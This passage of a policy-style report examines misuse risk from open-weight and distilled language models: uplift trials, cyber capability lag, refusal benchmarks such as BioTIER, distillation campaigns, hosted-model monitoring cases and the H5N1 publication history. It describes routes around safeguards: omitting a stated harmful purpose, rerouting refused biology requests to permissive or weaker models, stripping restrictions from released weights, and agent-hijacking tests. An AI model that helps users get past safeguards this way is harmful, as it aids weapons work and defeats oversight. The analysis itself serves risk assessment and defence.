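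The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22. The models helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but did not clearly help them finish.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did not have to join the tasks into one project. Other features made it harder, such as the ban on studying between sessions or asking anyone for help. It isn't clear which set of differences matters more.

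### Attack plans with a fixed threshold

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) returned to written plans with many more people. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and about 140 of them worked on biology. Some used an unreleased frontier model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

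The researchers decided beforehand to count uplift as material only if the model improved a rating by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards in that area and retested the model before releasing it more widely.

In biology, the trial found no material uplift, which is a weaker finding than no uplift. A gain of 8% of the scale would not have counted as material, and neither would a large gain confined to new plans. The rule also relies on averages, which can hide a few very good plans, like the one that accounted for most of the Kimi group's points in the Beam trial. Because nobody carried out the plans, the experts' ratings are only predictions.

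Amazon's and Anthropic's results, which seem to conflict, came from studies with different models, participants, tasks and scoring. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. Models have also improved since the 2025 trials. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocols written with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol with Mythos Preview.

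### Why gains on screen exceed gains at the bench

On a written test, a participant can get the mark by copying the model's answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the same person has to carry out the steps themselves and notice when something is going wrong.

Mistakes also have more serious consequences in the lab than on a test, because a wrong choice of material can waste days and delay everything that depends on it. In one of Active Site's tasks, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests sooner than the control group, but their requests were about as likely to be right. Experts might have caught such errors, but novices often lack the knowledge to.

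Some laboratory skills are tacit, meaning people learn them by watching and practising and find them hard to put into words. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. An early version of the Los Alamos study used a form of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to a text-based reasoning model, which seemed to solve the problem, although users complained that its long replies slowed them down.

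Participants may also have used the models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells, so more use of the same kind might not have helped. In an essay for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the trial adds that users can take a long time to learn what a model is good for, and that other companies may need months to build useful tools around it, so a short trial of a new model misses the benefits of both.

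Researchers disagree about how much the need for tacit skill protects against misuse. Chan and colleagues conclude that it is still a substantial barrier, but they cite a later analysis arguing that researchers overstate this barrier. Anthropic's pilot gives that argument some support. So does the high success rate of Active Site's control group at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Chan and colleagues also describe laboratory robots that have carried out instructions written by AI. Where robots can do the physical work, computer-based results may become better predictors of laboratory results.

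### Single steps and whole projects

The difference between helping with a step and helping someone finish is partly arithmetic. Suppose that a project has six steps, that each must succeed, and that success at one does not affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of finishing is then

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of completing one step. In an invented example, a novice has a 25% chance at every step with the internet alone and a 50% chance with a model. The model doubles the novice's chance at each step and multiplies the chance of finishing by 64. Yet the chance of finishing is still only 1.6%, because it was about 0.02% to begin with.

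This is reassuring about one novice making one attempt, but much less so if the conditions change:

| Conditions | Chance per step, without and with the model | Chance of finishing without the model | Chance of finishing with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 25% and 50% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| One try at each step, with a better model | 25% and 75% | 0.02% | 17.8% |
| Three tries at each step, with the first model | 58% and 88% | 3.7% | 44.9% |

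The better model adds another 25 points at each step, but this raises the chance of finishing by 16 points, compared with 1.5 for the first model. When a task has many steps, models can therefore improve for some time with little effect on the chance of finishing, which then rises quickly. Patience has an even larger effect in this example, and no company can cut off a person who runs a model privately.

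The risk also depends on how many people try. If 1,000 novices each made one attempt, the first model would raise the expected number of successes from about 0.2 to 16. Even a 1.6% chance of success per person would be a serious risk for a harm as severe as a pandemic.

Average success rates can also understate the danger if ability varies. Suppose one novice in ten has a 95% chance of success at each step with the first model and the rest have a 45% chance, so the average is still 50%. The overall chance of finishing rises from 1.6% to about 8%, almost entirely because of the more able tenth.

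The calculation can also err in the other direction. If one step stays at 5% because the model is bad at it, doubling the chances at the other five leaves the chance of finishing below 0.2%. Active Site's results look somewhat like this, with progress at many stages but few completed projects. The risk then depends on whether a later model, a skilled accomplice or a commercial service can supply the missing step.

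### What carries over to distilled models

Nobody has published a computer-based or laboratory uplift trial of an openly released distilled reasoning model with its safeguards removed. The Beam trial came closest, but it left the models' refusals in place. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index listed no human uplift trial for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI, three of the main publishers of open weights at the time.

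The published trials mostly tested large models that companies host:

| Trial | Models | Safeguards during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two language models from 2023 | Teams received advice on getting round them |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Removed for experts, kept for students |
| Anthropic's planning trials | Claude models, including Opus 4 | Removed |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | In place |
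| Romero-Severson and colleagues | OpenAI's o1 | No changes reported |
| Hong and colleagues | The leading models of mid-2025 | Safety classifiers switched off |
| Gupta and colleagues | An unreleased frontier model | Tested before Amazon added further protections |

These results can still set an upper limit on how much a weaker distilled model would help novices. If the best models of mid-2025 gave novices little help in the laboratory with their safety classifiers off, a distillate that is weaker in every relevant way should give them no more. This argument is reasonable for DeepSeek's original R1 distillates. But the limit is loose, since Active Site's estimate allows for a 2.6-fold increase in success at a typical task. Switching off classifiers also doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model, so the trial may not have shown everything the models could do.

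Newer distillates may be at least as capable as the models in Active Site's trial. If the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only three or four months, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, they passed those models long ago, at least in general ability. The upper limit from a 2025 trial does not apply to a distillate made in late 2026 from a much stronger teacher.

Among distillates of the same age, smaller models are probably weaker mainly because they contain less knowledge, as the science scores of the R1 distillates suggest. Biology depends heavily on specific facts, so a small model may reason fluently from a false premise, and novices would be the least able to notice. An expert could correct the mistakes and still benefit from the reasoning, so the gap in usefulness between a distillate and a large model may be narrower for experts. The laboratory trials described here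 tested only novices.

The R1 distillates also work only with text, so they cannot examine a photograph of a failed experiment. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because Active Site's participants got no measurable benefit from uploading more images.

Search tools could supply some of the knowledge a distilled model lacks, as with the filtered models described earlier. But people in the control group can search too, so a distilled model with search provides uplift only if it finds better sources than a novice would, or explains them better. Online searches also leave records with other companies, so the user loses some of the privacy of running a model at home.

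A trial could settle much of this by adding a third group that uses an unguarded distillate, alongside one with only the internet and one with a hosted model that has its normal safeguards. Comparing the distillate group with the internet-only group would measure uplift, and comparing it with the hosted-model group would show whether the distillate offers anything that people can't already get from a hosted service. METR's essay puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million and notes that most of the cost of such trials is fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple. The third group would still need enough people for a meaningful comparison.

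Timing is a harder problem, because the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and developers released four new frontier models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. The essay therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker written tests for each model in between. If a trial reveals a danger, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it has already released. The essay acknowledges that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases. Developers of open-weight models would need the trial results before release, or a safety margin wide enough to cover what a later trial might find.

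## Evaluations and field reports on models already released

Large human trials take months, and developers release new weights faster than that, so the evidence on most open-weight models comes from quicker tests by governments and independent groups, and from what AI companies observe on their own services. The 2026 tests found open-weight models a few months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills and much further behind in refusing dangerous requests. Field reports are harder to interpret because a company can monitor only the models it hosts.

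### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, defenders can use the new ability and prepare for its misuse while a company still controls access to it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, puts two leading open-weight models of 2026 four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattack skills. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

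AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network. The tasks ranged from problems for a technical person with little security knowledge to ones that call for ten years' experience. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, made its own estimates for one of these models, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026.

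| Tester | Ability | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills overall | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

AISI treats its seven-month figure as the weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long project going. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than the table suggests.

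The two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price partly makes up for a lower success rate, because an attacker can make more attempts for the same money.

#### What the cyber lag implies for biology

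AISI warns that its results support no inference about other abilities. Open-weight developers might, for example, catch up more slowly in practical biology than in hacking. Software can check at once whether a cyberattack worked, so a developer can improve a model by letting it practise. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2's successor, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A biology experiment needs a laboratory and takes days or weeks, which makes such practice much harder to arrange.

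Open-weight models have almost caught up with the leading closed models on written science questions. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it correctly answered 91.4% of the doctoral-level questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Neither test covers dangerous biology. The non-profit SaferAI tested dual-use biology and placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

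All these figures describe very large models. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so hardly anyone could run it at home. The lag must be longer for a distilled model that fits on an ordinary computer, although nobody seems to have measured it for biology. It may not be much longer, because in August Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored close to a model of GLM-5.2's size on a general index.

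### Two tests of a sudden advance

In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautioned that its lag estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. Two later releases provide partial evidence about the timing.

The first was Moonshot's Kimi K3. The British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the hosted model and four days before the company's own deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which shows that it can break into a small, weakly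 defended network without human help once someone gives it initial access. In a test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20.

UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in these tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberately included attack route, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected targets.

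GLM-5.3 came much closer to the leading models. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Anthropic then tested how well it and Mythos Preview could build working attacks on software. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). An open-weight model had nearly matched this part of the April advance in about five months, which was within the range of lags that AISI had measured for earlier models.

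The two weeks of extra work on safety apparently achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but never defeated those of Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, whose products compete with GLM-5.3, so outside confirmation is important. In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

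### Why testers disagree about GLM-5.2's refusals

Two evaluations of GLM-5.2 seem to contradict each other. SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its tests. CAISI found that it refused most malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a publicly known method of bypassing refusals.

The results are easier to reconcile once one looks at the requests:

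| Tester | Requests | GLM-5.2's response |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 30 single messages that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | 10 long tasks in building software attacks | Refused none |
| SaferAI | Offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |

Security professionals and criminals do much of the same work, so CAISI gave each of its 30 requests a plainly harmful purpose to make refusal the right answer. The ten long tasks came from a test of ability and stated no such purpose. SaferAI was also measuring ability, and such tests usually present a technical problem without mentioning a victim. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that state a harmful purpose and to help with the same work when none is stated.

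CAISI draws this conclusion, but its comparison does not isolate the cause, because the two sets of requests also differed in form. One consisted of single messages and the other of tasks with up to 300 turns. Part of the difference in results could come from refusal training that covers conversation but not long tasks. Giving the model the same long tasks with and without a stated malicious purpose would distinguish between the two explanations.

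Refusals that depend on a stated purpose mainly stop people who are careless or naive. A serious attacker can leave the purpose out, which takes no technical skill and no change to the weights. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so consistently in SaferAI's tests that the group couldn't finish its cyber benchmark. That is safer, but security teams doing legitimate work might run into the same refusals.

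Although GLM-5.2 was less safe in other respects, it did fairly well at resisting hijacking by outsiders. CAISI tried 31 published methods of hijacking a model that works as an agent, such as hiding instructions in an email it reads, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood more of CAISI's own attacks than other open-weight models did, though fewer than the American models. These results show how well the model protects its user from outsiders, but not what the user can get it to do.

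### Refusals of dangerous biology requests

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without added filters, because people would typically use the American models as hosted services and the Chinese models as downloads. The comparison fairly describes the protection in practice. It does not show that American companies train their models to refuse more, since the filters may have provided much of the protection, as DeepSeek's own filter did for R1.

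The broadest evidence comes from SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand and checked them over three rounds until they agreed. The prompts fall into three groups:

| Number of prompts | Subject | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| 249 | Information with the most catastrophic potential | Refuse everyone |
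| 149 | Legitimate research that someone could misuse | Refuse the general public, but answer verified researchers |
| 144 | Harmless biology, including subjects close to the dangerous ones | Answer everyone |

SecureBio tested the prompts on 52 models that ten developers released between 2022 and 2026. On the 398 prompts in the first two groups, the least cautious model refused fewer than 10% and the most cautious refused almost all. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

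Many of the least cautious models were old or small, and those are less worrying because their answers are more likely to be wrong or vague. BioTIER does not yet score answer quality. But age and size alone don't explain why even the best open-weight model scored low, since the 52 models included 2026 releases. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months more advanced than open-weight models, and argues that closed models' strong safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are free to download.

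A model can evidently refuse most dangerous biology requests and still be useful to biologists. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless prompt, and the lowest score was 75%. The most cautious models wrongly refused more often, but mostly on questions close to a dangerous subject, where a careful person might also hesitate. By contrast, some of the retrained R1 distillates described earlier refused the great majority of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

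#### Safeguards that change after release

Several models' scores changed while SecureBio was finishing the study. Over three months, refusals of dangerous prompts by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added service-level refusals, and its performance on harmless prompts did not get worse. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

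A hosted model's score is therefore valid only for the day of the test. Google could strengthen the safeguards for every Gemini user at once, and the other two companies' safeguards weakened just as quickly. The score for published weights stays the same, but it describes only the original copy. Anyone who modifies the model can lower its score to almost nothing, so for open-weight models BioTIER measures what a casual user encounters. SecureBio has not yet tested how the refusals hold up against prompts designed to defeat them, or in languages other than English.

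### Unauthorised distillation

Distillation is one possible reason some models are capable but weak at refusing harmful requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says it traced each campaign to a company through IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms.

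Its September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, some of them much larger:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
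| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure given |
| Z.ai | None reported | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | None reported | No figure given |

DeepSeek trained the R1 distillates on about 800,000 examples. The campaigns involved many times that number of exchanges, but an exchange doesn't necessarily yield a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers, and Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. In other exchanges, Claude graded or cleaned up material from elsewhere.

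#### Whether safeguards are lost on the way

In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. By September it said that the safeguards do not transfer. It also reported that, in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the training material hardly touched on those subjects. It published no data with that finding.

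Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims because the companies it accuses sell cheaper rivals to Claude. The February post also argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic has long supported and that would hold those rivals back. The Next Web observes that the company's main complaint about open weights has shifted from intellectual property theft to safety. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, notes that substantial commercial interests are at stake in the wider dispute over open models, in which the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia opposes Anthropic.

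Independent evidence supports part of the claim. The filters, monitoring and account bans around Claude can't transfer, because they are not in the text that a student model learns from. Learned refusals often weaken too, as the English-language comparisons of distilled models showed. But DeepSeek distilled the R1 models from its own model, so this weakening doesn't depend on whether the teacher's owner gave permission. Those studies also found that a developer can restore many refusals with about a thousand extra examples or fewer, so a distilled model that refuses very little reflects its developer's priorities as well as its training method.

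GLM-5.2 is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the claim. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not reply to Axios. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, so if it was distilled from those models, either some refusals survived or Z.ai added its own.

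The claim that dangerous abilities transfer without dangerous training material is plausible for reasoning skills, which carry over from one subject to another. It is less plausible for specific facts about pathogens, which a student model probably gets mostly from its starting model.

One detail in the September report suggests that a teacher's safeguards can limit what a student learns. Z.ai first tried to distill cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company because, according to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. When a teacher refuses a request, the student gets no worked solution to learn from. Filters on a hosted model may therefore slow the spread of the abilities they guard, as long as all comparable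 teachers have such filters too.

### Modified copies in circulation

People can already download thousands of modified models, and modified versions of new releases appear quickly. Versions of GLM-5.3 without its restrictions were circulating online about a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, according to a September 2026 article on the French news site Le Fil IA that summarised reporting by The Decoder.

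The risk depends mostly on how capable the best unguarded model is, and hardly at all on how many there are, because one good copy is enough for anyone with bad intentions. Counts are also hard to interpret. Upload counts on public hubs include many near-identical copies of the same model, compressed to different sizes. Download figures include automated systems and people who try a model once, and they miss copies that users share privately.

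### What monitoring of a hosted model can catch

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company believed that no private firm had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work, at a military research institute, was to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would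 refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and told other companies and governments. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests straight to more permissive models, and the virus research continued.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that these two models helped mainly with clerical tasks, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

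Safeguards blocked little of the work in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox for a customer of another covert reseller. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two researchers worked on toxins, largely for medical purposes, and one of them told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports. Anthropic had built its filters to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

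In these cases, the filters stopped the most alarming requests, and the investigators could connect accounts, network infrastructure and requests that looked innocent on their own. They learned about research programmes that governments might not have known about. But three of the five projects went ahead mostly unhindered, and some users reached Claude through channels that keep no record of the content. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't distinguish good purposes from bad ones in this kind of work, and that companies also need to know who their users are.

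If the same scientists had used an open-weight model on their own computers, there would have been no blocked request to start the first investigation and no account to ban. In a similar case elsewhere in the report, a researcher in China used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences and connected it to another model that he ran on an internal network. Anthropic could examine his work with Claude but had no access to the other model.

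The first case also shows how an open release can undermine safeguards on closed models. Blocking a request helps only if the next-best model is much worse or blocks it too. Anthropic does not say whether the more permissive models in that case had open weights, but a capable open-weight model is always available as a fallback, and no company can tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

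These people were trained scientists, several with state support, so the cases are weak evidence about novices like those in the uplift trials. They had also gone to considerable trouble to reach Claude when they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free, which suggests Claude was still more useful to them, or at least more convenient. But Anthropic could see only people who chose Claude, so its records would leave out any scientists who were satisfied with an open-weight model.

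In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It describes its findings as evidence of persistent attempts by state-linked researchers to get round its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats". Bettelheim and Owens (2026) also quote this caveat in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

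### The absence of a known attack

By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sees this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. There is no publicly known biological attack involving an open-weight model either.

How much such silence proves depends on how often one would expect to hear of an attack if the model were dangerous. Suppose that a model leads to λ attacks a year on average, that they occur independently, and that a share d of them becomes public and is traced to the model. The chance of hearing of none in T years is then

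P(no known attack) = e^(−λdT)

The table gives this chance for three invented rates of known attacks (λd):

| Known attacks to be expected | Chance of none in one month | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 a year | 14% | Practically zero |
| 1 a year | 92% | 14% |
| 1 in ten years | 99% | 82% |

A month without a reported serious attack is decent evidence against a wave of attacks that everyone would notice, but almost no evidence against a rate of one attack a year. Ruling out a wave is useful for cyberattacks, which are common and usually limited in damage, and Lambert has a point against anyone who predicted immediate disaster. But even one pandemic-scale event in ten years would be far too many, and two years without one could not rule out that rate.

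Most misuse of these models may never become known. Investigators can often establish how an attacker broke into a network without learning what software was used to write the attack. If the attacker ran the model privately, the only record of its role may be on the attacker's machine. A biological attack would be hard to overlook, but it might be mistaken for a natural outbreak, and the model's role could remain unknown.

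Biological projects are also slow. Few participants in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory. Someone who began a harmful project with a model released this autumn might not produce results until well into 2027. The record since R1's release in January 2025 also mostly concerns models weaker than today's, so it doesn't show that current models are safe.

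Reports of mass harm may be absent because the models give too little help, or because hardly anyone wants to use them for that purpose. The second possibility is less comforting, because a single person with that intent could change it. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. The survey reports informed opinion, which cannot substitute for observation.

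The record also omits attacks that were prevented. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Defenders are probably at a greater disadvantage in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

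## Case histories: withholding and sharing dangerous biological findings

Biologists, journal editors and governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to publish research that someone could misuse. Their decisions are the nearest precedent for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can take back a paper or a set of weights once others have it. They seldom withheld a finding for long, partly because reviewers usually saw the work only after it was finished and partly because nobody had prepared a way to share the details only with people who needed them.

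### Classified or unrestricted

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from US universities. A National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson concluded in 1982 that a good deal of technology had leaked, but that open communication of fundamental research had contributed little. The Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) left federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the work, and was supposed to consider doing so before awarding the grant.

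The policy left almost no option between secrecy and full publication. Classification can work for a weapons laboratory, but it suits infectious disease research badly because many of the people who need the results are foreign health officials without American security clearance. The administration did allow restrictions under existing statutes, an exception that *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, calls a loophole. Export control law is one such statute, and a similar European law later complicated the most important case in this history.

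### Journal editors and the Fink report

The anthrax letters of 2001 made biological attack a pressing concern, and in February 2003 a group of 32 journal editors released a joint statement on sensitive research. According to Park, in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, they urged other editors to take security seriously and improve how they reviewed such papers. They also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to check the results. These aims conflict because the details that let a colleague repeat an experiment may also help someone with bad intentions. The editors said that a journal should have a paper changed or decline to publish it when its likely harm outweighs its benefits, and that each journal would make that judgement for itself.

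In 2004, a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. It left decisions about publication largely to scientists and journals, and recommended a national board to advise them. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) that year.

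The board's first prominent case came in 2005, after scientists recreated the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Some of their colleagues thought it irresponsible to bring back an extinct and devastating virus. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the board unanimously recommended full publication because it judged the benefits to outweigh the risks.

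### The H5N1 influenza papers

In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu behaves in people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

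According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board valued the main discovery because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, and health officials needed to know. But the board feared that the specific findings would allow others to make such a virus, so it first recommended, in December 2011, that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out certain details. The recommendation was not binding. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back.

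Fouchier had already described the discovery at a conference in Malta in September, but redaction could still have protected the methods. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this type of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

#### The WHO meeting and the reversal

In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a small group, mostly flu specialists, to discuss what to do. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. MDedge reports that the group supported full publication after a delay, so that experts could first review laboratory safety and explain the work to the public. The group rejected redaction for these two papers because health officials would still have needed the missing details, and nobody could quickly create a lawful way to send them.

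The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. By then both teams had revised their papers, and the members had received a classified security briefing and new, unpublished information about the virus in the wild. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

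The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's paper contained. The majority thought the altered viruses were not both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so nobody could soon misuse the paper. The minority thought the viruses were probably both. They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the results to improve flu monitoring in animals and the choice of vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, in which case the findings could even distract the people watching for it.

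The second recommendation does not show that the first was simply a mistake, because by then the board was judging different manuscripts with more information. Even the majority thought the revised papers still raised dual-use concerns, and it advised keeping out of Fouchier's paper any information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. The options had also narrowed, because with no way to share the redacted details, leaving them out would have kept them from nearly everyone.

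#### The Dutch export licence

The board could advise American agencies and journals, but Fouchier worked in the Netherlands. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to a journal abroad, because European rules on dual-use goods also cover some technical information. Fouchier objected that basic scientific research was exempt. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board asked for redaction.

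Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether papers like his need a licence. A district court sided with the government in 2013, reasoning that the project had a practical aim and so was not purely basic research. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the licence question. The dispute showed that a government could stop an unclassified paper, at least temporarily, using a law written mainly for equipment and materials.

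#### Why no controlled-access system was ready

The NSABB said the need for a secure way to share sensitive findings with selected scientists had "never been more apparent". It noted that many of the unresolved questions were legal but did not propose answers. One difficulty was that export laws usually exempt openly published information, so sharing details only with a private list of readers could bring those details under export control. An American agency that kept the list might also have received freedom-of-information requests for the documents.

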